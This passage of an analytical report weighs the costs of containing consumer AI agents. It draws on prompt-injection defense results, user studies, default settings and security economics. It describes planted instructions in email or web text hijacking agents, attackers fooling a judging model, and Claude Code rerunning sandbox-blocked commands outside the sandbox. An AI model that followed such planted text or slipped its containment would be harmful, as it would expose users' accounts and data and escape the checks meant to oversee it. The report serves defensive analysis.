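Anthropic's own safety filters blocked both Opus models on some harmless tasks that involved passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES avoided some of those refusals by hiding the text, so the gain for Opus 5.5 doesn't mean that hiding information makes an agent more capable. The other three models give a cleaner estimate, a loss of 5 to 11 percentage points. For a household that gives its agent one task a day, that is 18 to 40 more failures a year. If somebody notices each failure and spends 10 minutes doing the task by hand, the lost time is worth $61 to $134 a year at $20 an hour.

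In return, SPIDES blocked every attack, while 58 to 96% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agents. Those success rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the test assumed the worst case, in which an attacker whose text reaches the model largely controls what it does next. With a stricter masking design, which lets the agent see only simple values such as numbers from untrusted text, GPT-5.6 Terra completed 43% of tasks instead of 88%.

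SPIDES still prompted the user for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, which would mean about nine prompts a day for someone running five tasks. The researchers assumed that the user always answered correctly. The design also depends on website owners to label which parts of their pages are trustworthy or private. All the test sites had accurate labels, so results on real websites would probably be worse.

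### What the extra checking adds to the model bill

AI companies charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Zverev and colleagues estimated that a task costs $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without it. At one task a day, that is $135 to $518 a year with SPIDES and $62 to $241 without it. Much of the extra cost comes from calling the second model. The researchers assumed full price for text that the model rereads, but providers often discount it, so actual bills could be lower.

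*Kairos* (2026) describes a cheaper approach. Fixed rules decide most actions without calling a model, and a second model judges only the cases the rules can't decide. This added 17.7% to token use in normal operation and 33.6% under attack, when more cases went to the second model. An increase of 17.7% would add $64 to $191 a year to Meria's estimated model bill of $360 to $1,080. The approach gives up some security, because the main model still reads untrusted text and an attacker might manipulate the second model into allowing a bad action.

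### What restricted modes switch off

Consumer products often switch off whole abilities. For example, claude.ai's containers don't outlast the session, so the agent cannot keep a file there of which bills it has paid. When Claude Cowork opens a folder as read-only, it can add up a year of receipts but cannot save the spreadsheet in the same folder.

Some restrictions interrupt the user with requests for approval. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent cannot fetch a web page or install a program until the user approves the address. Whether this saves time overall depends on how varied the work is. Someone whose agent uses the same five websites approves each one once, but someone who asks it to research holidays may get a new request every few minutes.

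A browser agent can also work logged out of the user's accounts. A planted instruction then cannot make the agent spend money from those accounts or read private messages, though it could still make the agent leak whatever the user typed into the request. The agent can compare electricity prices, but it cannot open the user's bill, check whether last month's payment arrived or change the payment date. Someone who mainly wants prices compared therefore loses almost nothing, but the agent is no use to someone who wants the bill paid.

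## How do people choose when safety costs money or effort?

The break-even rates above help only users who compare them with the actual risk. The most direct test of whether people make such comparisons is an experiment on two-factor login, in which a user enters a code from a text message as well as a password. Like a permission prompt, the code takes a little time at every use and protects against a loss that may never happen.

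### A simulated bank with real money

*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) is named after a common complaint that users will always choose dancing pigs over security. Its 150 participants were US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each got an account at a simulated bank for five days. Some started with $5 and lost it if they failed to log in once a day. Others started with $1 and could earn another dollar a day, up to $5. Participants who finished kept the money left in their account.

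At sign-up, participants chose whether to turn on two-factor login. The site showed them the chance of being hacked (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much of that risk two-factor login would remove (50% or 90%). Participants knew that the "hacker" was a script that emptied accounts at random. Five days after the game ended, they could play again under newly drawn conditions. The first game was finished by 125 people, and 107 of them finished the second.

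The researchers called a choice rational if it left the participant better off after accounting for the value of their time. They calculated the code's value by multiplying the chance of a hack, the share of that risk the code removed, and the $5 at stake. With a 20% risk and 50% protection, the code was worth 50 cents. They valued time at $4.97 an hour, their estimate of what these workers earn. Participants spent an average of 142 seconds logging in over the whole first game, which is worth about 20 cents.

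In the first game, 48% of participants chose rationally, about the share expected if everyone had chosen at random, and in the second game 58% did.

| Risk setting | Better choice | Rational choices, first game | Rational choices, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Decline the code | 33% | 46% |
| Medium | Depends on the person's login time | 48% | 58% |
| Highest | Accept the code | 63% | 75% |

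People made mistakes in both directions. In the first game, 67% of those at the lowest risk accepted a code worth less than 5 cents to them, while 37% of those at the highest risk turned down one worth at least $1.25. Acceptance was about as common at the lowest risk as at the highest. A clear gap appeared only in the second game, where 54% accepted at the lowest risk and 75% at the highest. In the study's statistical model, however, a higher stated risk did increase acceptance in the first game after accounting for the other conditions. The odds of accepting were also 2.3 times as high for people who started with the full $5 as for those who had to earn it.

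Some of the apparent overcaution may have been sensible. The calculation includes the risk of a hack only once per game, but the script ran every evening. If the stated risk applied each time, the code was worth more than calculated.

Between the games, participants learned how long the code took them, and those who had been slow to log in were slightly less likely to choose the code the second time. Fewer than 10 of the participants who had lost their money came back, so the experiment can't show what people learn from a loss.

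Redmiles and colleagues also estimated what would happen if Mechanical Turk offered two-factor login to its real workers. They assumed that a quarter of workers had weak passwords and a 20% yearly risk of being hacked, and that the rest had a 1% risk. For every 1,000 workers, universal use would take up $275 worth of time a week and prevent $148 in losses. If only the workers who stood to gain used it, it would cost $32 and prevent $128 in losses. The inputs are guesses, but the estimate shows how a safeguard can cost a population more than it saves overall while still benefiting some of its members.

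If about half of people choose wrongly when they can see the risk on the screen, agent users, who don't know their risk, will probably do no better.

### What buyers say they would pay

In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues measured how much people value individual protections on internet-connected household devices. They told 180 people that they could earn a discount coupon for a new $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. Participants then made a series of choices, such as between a $35 coupon for a version without security updates and a smaller coupon for one with automatic updates. Someone who would accept a $20 coupon for the version with updates, but not a $15 one, values the updates at between $15 and $20. The researchers promised to honor one randomly selected choice, so participants had a reason to answer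 honestly.

| Improvement on a $60 device | Estimated extra payment |
|---|---|
| Cloud storage that doesn't identify the user, instead of storage that does | $13.31 |
| Password instead of no access control | $12.74 |
| Automatic security updates instead of none | $12.26 |
| No data sharing instead of sharing with third parties | $11.80 |
| Automatic updates instead of manual ones | $5.75 |
| Multi-factor login instead of a password | Nothing measurable |
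| Most protective label instead of least protective, across five features | $38.36 |

Participants considered multi-factor login safer than a password but wouldn't pay extra for it, mainly because it is more trouble to use. They also considered a device without cloud storage safer than one with anonymous cloud storage, yet would pay $7.54 less for it because they wanted the features the cloud provided. Containing an agent often makes it more trouble to use and removes features too. If people value containment in the same way, they may pay for limits they rarely notice and refuse ones that get in their way.

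People would pay $38.36 for all five protections on the label together, but the separate estimates for each protection add up to about $62. Surveys that cover one safeguard at a time can therefore overstate what people would spend on safety overall.

Even the lower figure may be too high. Emami-Naeini and colleagues had no device to sell and gave every participant a $10 bonus instead. They recruited people who were already interested in buying such a device and showed them the protections beside the price.

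Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024), in *IoT Market Dynamics*, looked for the same preference in actual sales. They linked higher sales to devices that offered security and privacy at an affordable price, with information about both at the point of purchase. They couldn't establish what caused the higher sales, so the finding suggests that some buyers care about security and privacy but doesn't show how much they would pay for them.

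People can seem much less careful when they are offered money to take a risk. Redmiles and colleagues cite an experiment by Christin and colleagues (2011) in which 43% of participants were willing to run an untrusted program for $1. Those participants may have assumed that researchers wouldn't harm them. Still, the same person could easily pay $12 extra for a speaker with security updates and run an untrusted program for $1, because only the speaker comes with a label explaining the risk.

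### What agent users want and what they do

The closest evidence of what people would pay for safety in AI products comes from a survey about chat assistants. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 US users to choose between hypothetical subscription plans. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations. That is $134 a year, which would cover the local virtual machine estimated earlier ($36) but not the separate computer ($310).

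Their actual spending gives reason for doubt, since only 32% of ChatGPT users and 18% of Gemini users in the same survey had a paid plan, including plans that an employer or school paid for. Zou's estimate also leaves out the cases in which respondents rejected both plans, so it shows how people choose between plans but gives little evidence of whether they would pay for protection at all.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults about handing everyday tasks to agents. People were more willing to delegate when they trusted the agent and expected to save money. Privacy concerns made no separate difference once the researchers accounted for such factors. In their written answers, participants often wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final say. The researchers asked what participants would pay for the agent,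 but not what they would pay to keep the final say.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five tasks with made-up files and a test email account. After each task, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sending an email to a professor scored 4.65. The other tasks scored between 2.40 and 2.85, including checking which version of an assignment to hand in, which the researchers considered the highest-stakes task. An email couldn't be taken back once sent, whereas the students could verify the agent's answer about the assignment before using it.

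All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as a risk of the email task. One had explicitly told the agent to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Eighteen of the 20 rated OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none refused to use it in future. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks.

A 45-minute session with one email probably overstates people's willingness to put up with prompts, because it is too short for them to get tired of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on time and fatigue, as well as on trust and how risky the task feels.

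Posts by people who run OpenClaw at home show different priorities. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts from January to April 2026 by their main concern. About 23% were about the cost of running the agent, while about 10% were about what it could access and who controlled that access. Users often gave their agents more access over time. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for an agent, and another wanted an agent to stop asking permission for things the user had already requested.

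People see a surprise charge on their monthly bill and can post about it, but they may not notice a stolen password. The two-to-one ratio of posts about money to posts about safety therefore doesn't show that users care twice as much about money. Most posts that mentioned risk described access the user had granted rather than harm the user had suffered.

### Separate computers and exposed agents

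The computers people bought for OpenClaw look like better evidence of demand for safety, because the buyers spent real money. In May 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that Mac minis were in short supply and some versions were gone from Apple's store. If people were paying around $800 to keep an agent away from their files, they would seem to value containment highly.

Isolation was one of several motives for buying a Mac mini. The computer can also stay on around the clock, uses little power, makes little noise and can run Apple-only apps such as Messages. The purchase shows that all these benefits together were worth the price to the buyer, but not how much isolation alone was worth.

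The versions that sold out also suggest that buyers had other motives. Machines with 64 or 96 GB of memory were especially hard to find. According to *OpenClaw on a Mac mini*, a company blog post, an agent that calls a model over the internet needs only about 2 GB, and a rented server at €7.99 a month could do the same work as the $800 computer. Large amounts of memory are useful for running the model itself at home, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, also cited demand for local AI. Data centers caused part of the shortage by taking much of the world's supply of memory chips.

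One Reddit user quoted by Ma and colleagues put OpenClaw on a rented Amazon server specifically to keep it away from personal files, though a single post doesn't show how common this choice was.

At the same time, many owners left their agents reachable by strangers. In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys, a company that maps computers connected to the internet, reports finding 21,639 exposed copies of OpenClaw on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. "Exposed" means that a stranger could find the control page, but most copies still required an access token, a kind of password, to use it.

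Later counts vary widely. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the security company found more than 40,000 exposed copies of OpenClaw in its first 24 hours of scanning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that these copies shared 28,663 internet addresses, so there were probably fewer owners than copies.

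| Date (2026) | Source of the count | Exposed copies |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 |
| 31 March | Censys, as reported by CyberDesserts | 63,070 |
| Late March | Live checks, as reported by *ASTELD* | Over 500,000 |

The last two figures come from about the same time and differ by a factor of eight. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, takes the larger one from other sources. The smaller one, from *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026), is more reliable because it includes only copies that responded to Censys on the day of the scan and that Censys could identify as OpenClaw. None of the scans gives the total number of OpenClaw users, so they can't show what share of owners were careless.

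Exposure to the internet is also a poor measure of how little owners care about safety. At least 30% of the copies Censys found in January appeared to run on Alibaba's cloud servers. Renting a server keeps the agent away from the owner's files at home, but the owner may open its control page to the internet to reach it. Some of the exposed agents may belong to people who paid for isolation and set it up badly.

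### Weighing costs, lacking information or putting it off

Much of this behavior is what one would expect from people who weigh money and effort in a rough but sensible way. The students wanted to approve an email they couldn't take back but let the agent search files freely. Device buyers paid for automatic updates but not for an extra login step. An owner who exposes a control page may find that easier than the encrypted connection OpenClaw's documentation recommends. These choices fit Herley's argument about users' time, but that argument can't be the whole explanation, since more than a third of the bank participants at the highest risk refused a code worth at least six times the value of the time it took on average.

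Poor information explains more of people's choices. In the study by Emami-Naeini and colleagues, people who correctly understood the security terms would pay about $4 more for a protection than people who understood none. Participants would also pay about $23 more for a device with no security information than for one labeled as having bad practices, because many assumed that an unlabeled device was about as safe as the rest of the market. Nearly everyone in Zou's survey was concerned about privacy, but knowledge, such as knowing whether the company trained its models on conversations, predicted who took protective action. Knowledge may not cause that action, since people who already intend to act may look up the policy first.

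People can price protection well when the risk is easy to understand. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label that guaranteed no data leak, and the average bid was close to the theoretically best one. Agent users have no such guarantee and no simple list of possible losses. CyberDesserts reports that the number of exposed OpenClaw copies fell sharply after peaking in February, and credits warnings and public scrutiny. This would support the idea that people make safer choices when they are better informed, although some owners may just have stopped using OpenClaw.

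Better information wouldn't fix everything, because people who know how large a risk is may still be unable to compare it with a few seconds of effort every day. Participants in the bank experiment knew the exact odds and still did no better than chance the first time.

The remaining explanation is *present bias*, the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits too much weight compared with later ones. Suppose that isolating an agent takes an hour, worth $20, and prevents an average of $25 in later losses. A person who values everything in the future at 70% of its real worth compares $20 of effort now with $17.50 of benefit, and puts the job off. If the same person decides today whether to do the job next month, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the person compares $14 with $17.50 and agrees to do it. Next month, the effort is immediate again, and the person puts the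 job off again.

None of these studies tests for present bias. Redmiles and colleagues leave it to future research, and their game paid out within days, so present bias had little chance to appear. An owner who never gets around to isolating OpenClaw might have present bias, or might just think the job isn't worth an hour. A vendor could distinguish these explanations by offering some new users the chance to set up isolation today and others the chance to set it up next week. If many more people accepted the offer for next week, present bias would be the likely reason.

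Habit may matter as much as any of these. In the bank experiment, the odds of choosing the code in the second game were 83 times as high for people who had chosen it in the first, even though everyone faced newly drawn risks. The earlier choice alone explained about 35% of the variation in the later one. Redmiles and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to stick with their first decision. Lasting personal differences could account for some of this consistency, since a person who always has a phone at hand will find the code easy both times. If agent users behave similarly, many who skip isolation when they install an agent will still lack it long after giving the agent access to their mail and payment card.

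## Why do default settings decide how many people are protected?

If people tend to stick with their first choice, a product's default setting matters a great deal, because most users never change it. They can, but doing so takes effort, the default looks like advice, and many people never think about it.

### How a default works

Even a small effort can affect how many people turn on protection. On a Mac, a Claude Code user can turn on the sandbox with one command but has to know that the command exists. On Linux, the user may also have to install two other programs and restart, according to Anthropic's documentation. A new user who finds isolation off may also conclude that the developers, who know the product best, consider it unnecessary.

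Inattention matters most when people are in a hurry. *The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which defaults strongly affected quick decisions but had little or no effect when people took longer. Someone installing an agent to get through a full mailbox probably won't study the settings.

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000), the classic study of defaults in retirement saving, examined a large US company's 401(k) plan, a retirement account that employees pay into from their salaries. New employees had to sign up until April 1998, when the company began enrolling them unless they declined. Among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company, 37% took part under the old rule and 86% under the new one. The lowest participation rate in any pay group rose from 13% to 80%, so the new default raised participation most among people who had been least likely to sign up.

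The new rule also led some people to save less. The company set the default contribution at 3% of pay, and 76% of participants hired under the new rule stayed there, although only 11% of earlier participants had picked that rate. Participants' average contribution fell from 7.4% to 4.4% of pay. Multiplying these averages by the participation rates gives the average saving across all these employees, which rose from about 2.7% to 3.8% of pay, a much smaller proportional gain than the one in participation. Similarly, a light sandbox that is on by default could protect many people but lead a few to think they don't need a virtual machine.

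Long-run gains may be smaller still, because employees often change jobs and withdraw their savings when they leave. After accounting for this, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Smaller than We Thought?* that automatic enrollment raises saving by only 0.6% of income.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by 27 percentage points on average. The effect was stronger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. Ten comparisons found no clear effect, and in two, fewer people chose the option when it was the default.

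### Google's two-step login

In 2021, Google began turning on two-step login for people who hadn't asked for it. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022), written by a director of account security at Google, announced that the company had enrolled over 150 million people this way and had also required two-step login for more than 2 million YouTube creators. It reported that compromised accounts had fallen by 50% "among those users."

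The enrollment figure is good evidence that a default can extend protection quickly, though Kim doesn't say how many people later switched the protection off. The 50% figure is harder to interpret because 9to5Google (2022) reports that Google was comparing enrolled users with "those not enrolled," which would make it a comparison of two groups rather than of the same people before and after.

HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) reports that Google enrolled only suitably configured accounts, so these probably differed from the others from the start. People who keep their account details up to date may also choose better passwords. Suppose attackers break into 2% of the other accounts each year and 1% of the enrolled ones, but would have broken into 1.5% of the enrolled ones without two-step login. The enrolled accounts would be compromised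 half as often as the others, but two-step login would have prevented only a third of the break-ins they would otherwise have had. Comparing the same accounts before and after enrollment would avoid this problem, but the result would also reflect any other change in Google's defenses or in the attacks.

Google also didn't disclose how many accounts were compromised, as Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* (2022) notes. Without that number, nobody outside Google can apply Herley's test of whether the protection is worth users' time. If attackers used to break into one account in 100 each year, halving the rate would save 750,000 of the 150 million accounts annually. If they broke into one in 10,000, it would save 7,500. If the extra step takes each user 10 seconds a week, or about 22 million hours a year in total, saving one account would take about 29 hours of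 users' time in the first case and about 2,900 in the second.

### The firewall in Windows XP

A firewall is closer to containment, because it limits what network traffic can reach a computer and rarely asks the user anything. Microsoft included one in Windows XP in 2001 but didn't turn it fully on by default. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread between computers whose owners had done nothing wrong except fail to install an update. Microsoft then said it would ship XP with the firewall fully on, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft To Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003). Steven Lipner, the company's director of security strategy, said the earlier default "was probably the right decision when we shipped XP."

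The change reached most users with Service Pack 2, a large free update released in August 2004. The security company Symantec was already counting *bots*, infected computers that attackers control remotely, by watching for machines that scanned the internet for other computers to infect.

| Period | Average number of bots Symantec detected per day |
|---|---|
| January to June 2004 | 30,000 |
| July to December 2004 | 5,000 |
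| December 2004 alone | 4,348 |
| January to June 2005 | 10,352 |

The timing suggests that the update helped. CRN's *Symantec*, a news story about the company's findings, reports that most of the drop came in mid-August, while Microsoft was rolling out Service Pack 2. The bots that disappeared had mostly been scanning two network entry points, ports 135 and 445. The new firewall blocked port 135 and limited port 445 to the local network.

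However, Service Pack 2 also repaired flaws that bots exploited, so the firewall's share of the drop is unknown. The count also leaves out computers that are still infected but have stopped scanning. The Honeynet Project, a security research group, had just estimated that attackers controlled as many as a million computers. The number of detected bots more than doubled in early 2005. Turner, Entwisle and colleagues (2005) suggest in *Symantec Internet Security Threat Report* that attackers worked harder as vulnerable computers became scarcer.

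Microsoft also found less malware on Windows XP Service Pack 2 than on older versions of XP. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reported that 79% of the copies of Blaster deleted by Microsoft's free removal tool were on the original version of XP, 21% were on Service Pack 1, and almost none were on Service Pack 2. For malware in general, Microsoft adjusted the removals for how often the tool ran on each version of Windows. Service Pack 2 accounted for 3% of these adjusted removals and the two older versions of XP for 63%, according to CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006).

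Matt Braverman, who wrote Microsoft's report, told CRN that Service Pack 2 wasn't the only reason. Microsoft had urged its users to turn on automatic updates, and people who install a service pack may also be less likely to open a suspicious attachment. To measure the firewall's effect alone, Microsoft would have had to compare similar computers with the same fixes installed, some with the firewall on and some with it off.

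The stricter default could also cause problems. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), a US government notice, warned that the update might interfere with some programs and advised people to back up their data first. Microsoft explained in *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* that it chose the stricter default because people had trouble finding security features and often ignored them for fear of breaking something.

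### What four agents do by default

The table shows what happens if the user changes nothing. The entries come from the companies' own descriptions, as of the dates given, except for OpenClaw's approval entry, which comes from the student test described earlier.

| Agent | Isolation | What needs approval | Network access | Steps to loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code (May 2026) | On, in a container on Anthropic's servers | The user has no commands to judge | Through Anthropic's servers, not the user's computer | One for each outside service the user connects |
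| Claude Cowork (May 2026) | On, in a virtual machine | The user chooses a folder but has no commands to judge | Code can reach approved addresses only | One for each extra folder or connector |
| Claude Code (October 2026) | Off | An automatic checker reviews riskier actions (August 2026) | Open to any command that passes the check | None, because the sandbox is already off |
| OpenClaw (June 2026) | Off | Nothing, when students had it send an email (early 2026) | Open, because tools run directly on the user's computer | None, because the sandbox is already off |

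Muse and dots also isolate each user from the start, on the vendors' machines. OpenClaw's September update may have changed its entry.

Anthropic chose Cowork's defaults for office workers and Claude Code's for programmers. That reasoning is weaker for OpenClaw, which many people without a programming background have installed.

Claude Code's sandbox helps only people who turn it on. It covers the commands Claude runs, but not Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow separate permission rules. On Windows, it works only if the user runs Claude Code inside WSL2, a Linux system within Windows. Even when a user has turned the sandbox on, Claude Code runs commands without it if it can't start, unless the user has also changed another setting.

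OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes isolation as optional, and claw-stack's *Policy Enforcement* (2026), a third-party guide, lists "off" as the default for personal use. Users can choose to isolate every session, or only sessions other than the main chat, such as group conversations. The second option makes sense if the danger comes from strangers in a group, but it doesn't help if the user asks the agent in the main chat to sort the mail and an email contains planted instructions.

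### Why vendors hesitate and how strict defaults backfire

A strict default can stop a product from working at all, as happened with the first version of Cowork. If Claude Code required its sandbox, many Windows users would have to install WSL2 before they could start it. Some would contact support, and others would choose a rival product.

A loose default keeps customers whom a strict one would drive away, but it exposes users to a risk that many never knew they had a choice about. Suppose a vendor gets a million new users. A strict default would drive away 2% of them, each worth $100 a year, while a loose one would cause one user in 1,000 to lose $5,000. The strict default would cost the vendor $2 million a year in sales. The loose one would cost users $5 million, very little of which would appear in the vendor's accounts.

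Strict defaults can also leave people less protected than milder ones. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent and, without containment, would lose an average of $100 a year each. A strict default prevents 90% of the losses while it is on, but blocks every new website until the user finds the right menu. After a few failed tasks, 40% of users switch off all containment. A milder default asks once about each new website. It prevents only 70% of the losses, but just 5% of users switch it off.

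| Default setting | Users protected | Total losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| Off, and 10% of users turn on the strict version | 100 | $91,000 |
| Strict, and 40% switch it off | 600 | $46,000 |
| Milder, and 5% switch it off | 950 | $33,500 |

With these numbers, the strict default is better than the milder one only if fewer than about 26% of users switch it off. Even when 40% do, losses are about half of what they would be if containment were off by default. Losses are higher if the people who switch it off are those who use the agent most. If those 400 users would lose an average of $150 each without containment, and the other 600 about $67, total losses under the strict default rise to $64,000.

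Vendors can reduce this problem by making small exceptions easier than large ones. Claude Code lets a user give the sandbox access to individual folders or web addresses, and Anthropic recommends adding a folder rather than letting a whole program run outside the sandbox. But some exceptions are broader than they look. If a user has told Claude Code to always allow *curl*, a command that transfers data over the internet, and the sandbox blocks it, Claude Code can rerun the command outside the sandbox without asking.

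NVIDIA recommends letting the agent work freely inside its own folder, permitting a short list of known exceptions, and asking the user about anything else. It advises against saving those approvals, because an attacker could later exploit a legitimate one. Asking every time makes each action safer, but it brings back some of the prompts that lead to approval fatigue. For a household, a reasonable compromise would probably be to save the approval for the electric company's website but ask about each new payee.

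### Should the user decide?

The case for letting users decide is that their risks differ. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a spare computer with no personal files or accounts gains little from a sandbox that breaks some of the agent's tools. For some people in the bank experiment, too, the login code wasn't worth the time. Defaults also work partly through inattention, so a user who keeps one hasn't necessarily agreed to it.

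One alternative is to offer no default and make everyone choose during installation. This works when people understand the question. Cowork asks which folder to share, and most users know where they keep sensitive files such as tax records. Asking whether to "enable sandboxing" is much less useful, because people often choose badly even when they can see the odds.

Protection can be on by default and still be optional. Someone running an agent on a spare computer can turn the sandbox off, while a user who has never heard of sandboxes is unlikely to turn one on. Too much protection is also easier to correct than too little, because the user sees a blocked task and can add an exception. A user with too little protection may learn of the problem only after the agent has deleted their email. European law is also moving toward requiring secure defaults in many products.

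When a user can change a default, the user's contacts still depend on a decision they have no part in. An attacker also has a reason to make the agent change the setting. NVIDIA therefore recommends that an agent never be allowed to edit its own configuration files, even with the user's approval, and that only the user be able to change them, by hand. Under this rule, the owner of the restricted mail agent could still raise its $200 card limit, but an attacker who fooled the agent with an email could not.

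## Why might vendors spend too little on containment?

A vendor decides how well to contain an agent, but the user and the user's contacts bear most of the losses when containment fails. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued that misplaced incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings. He expected trouble wherever the party able to protect a system isn't the one who suffers when it fails. For example, he wrote that medical payment systems paid for by insurers rather than hospitals fail to protect patients' privacy whenever it interferes with the insurers' data collection.

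### A $12 safeguard that the user declines

Suppose containment costs a user $12 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an incident, such as a leaked mailbox, from 5% to 1%. An incident costs the user $200 and outsiders $300.

| | User | Outsiders | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without containment | $10 | $15 | $25 |
| Expected yearly loss with containment | $2 | $3 | $5 |
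| Losses prevented | $8 | $12 | $20 |
| Cost of containment | $12 | $0 | $12 |
| Net result | −$4 | +$12 | +$8 |

The user declines because containment would cost them $12 and save them only $8, even though it would save everyone combined $20. The same thing happens at any price between $8 and $20. Above $20, declining is the right choice for everyone, so a user who skips containment isn't always an example of market failure. A local virtual machine, estimated earlier at $36 a year, would be worth the money only if an incident cost at least $900 in total.

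A vendor has little reason to build in containment. If it does and raises its price by $12, its users get $8 of protection for their money, and a rival that leaves containment out can offer them a better deal. The outsiders would gain $12, but they aren't customers, and most of them don't know that an agent is reading their letters.

The economist Hal Varian noticed the same pattern in 2000, when attackers were using hijacked home computers to flood large websites with traffic. As Anderson recounts, people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but not even $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* describes work by Camp and Wolfram, who compared insecure computers to air pollution and proposed tradable credits for vulnerabilities, like carbon credits. The US Council of Economic Advisers, in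 *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warned that private firms may rationally underinvest in security because of such externalities.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Even someone who bore every loss shouldn't try to prevent all of them. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Let *v* be the probability of a breach without extra spending, *L* the loss from a breach, and *S*(*z*, *v*) the probability that remains after the firm spends *z*. The expected net benefit is:

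(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad classes of the function *S*, the best amount never exceeds *vL*/*e*, or about 37% of the expected loss, *vL*.

A simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that *S* = *v* × *e*^(−*az*), where a larger *a* means more effective protection. An extra dollar then saves *avL* × *e*^(−*az*), which falls to $1 when *z* = ln(*avL*)/*a*. If *k* is *avL*, the saving per dollar when spending begins, the best budget is ln(*k*)/*k* of the expected loss. This share peaks at 1/*e*, or 37%, when *k* = *e*. When *k* is 10, the share is only 23%, because effective protection removes most of the risk cheaply. When *k* is below 1, even the first dollar saves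 less than a dollar, so the firm should spend nothing.

The table applies this to the $12 example, assuming that people can buy containment in any amount and that $12 still cuts the risk from 5% to 1%. It adds a vendor that loses $50 per incident in refunds and canceled subscriptions.

| Whose losses count | Loss per incident | Best yearly spending per user | Remaining chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
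| The vendor's | $50 | $0 | 5% |
| The user's | $200 | $2.19 | 3.7% |
| Those of the user and outsiders | $500 | $9.02 | 1.5% |

With these numbers, the vendor spends nothing unless an incident costs it at least about $149. So making a vendor bear a tenth of the losses may produce no protection, rather than a tenth of the ideal amount.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension of the model in which *L* also includes losses to other organizations and individuals. The ceiling then becomes 37% of everyone's expected loss, which raises it from $3.68 to $9.20 in this example.

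For the 37% rule to hold, protection has to improve smoothly with spending, each extra dollar has to help less than the one before, and some risk has to remain no matter how much is spent. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, mathematicians have extended the rule to many other forms of *S*, while Willemson and Hausken found cases in which it fails.

Containment often has to be bought whole, so protection doesn't improve smoothly with spending, as the rule requires. The $12 package exceeds the $9.20 ceiling, yet buying it leaves everyone $8 better off in total than buying nothing. The rule is therefore more useful to a vendor choosing among many small measures than to a user deciding whether to install a virtual machine. In the basic model, the threat is also fixed, whereas real attackers can switch to whichever agent is easiest to fool.

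Gordon and Loeb's model also implies that a company shouldn't always spend the most on protecting its most vulnerable information. *Investing in Cybersecurity* uses the example of a hypothetical appliance manufacturer with databases worth $100 million each. The company should spend $4 million on a database with a 60% chance of a breach but only $3 million on one with an 80% chance, because the first few million dollars are assumed to work especially well on the more vulnerable one. By the same logic, a vendor shouldn't set its budget just by ranking its agents by exposure.

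### The rush to market

Anderson blamed insecure software partly on how technology markets work. A product is often worth more when more people use it, the first copy is expensive while later copies cost almost nothing, and switching products is costly for customers. These conditions favor one dominant firm, so a company may gain more by releasing a product early than by making it secure first. He described this strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considered it perfectly rational in many such markets.

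A platform also has to attract outside developers. Anderson argued that mandatory security would have made Windows less valuable by making those developers' work harder. Agent vendors face a similar choice because strict limits can break the add-ons that make an agent useful, as happened with Cowork's local connectors.

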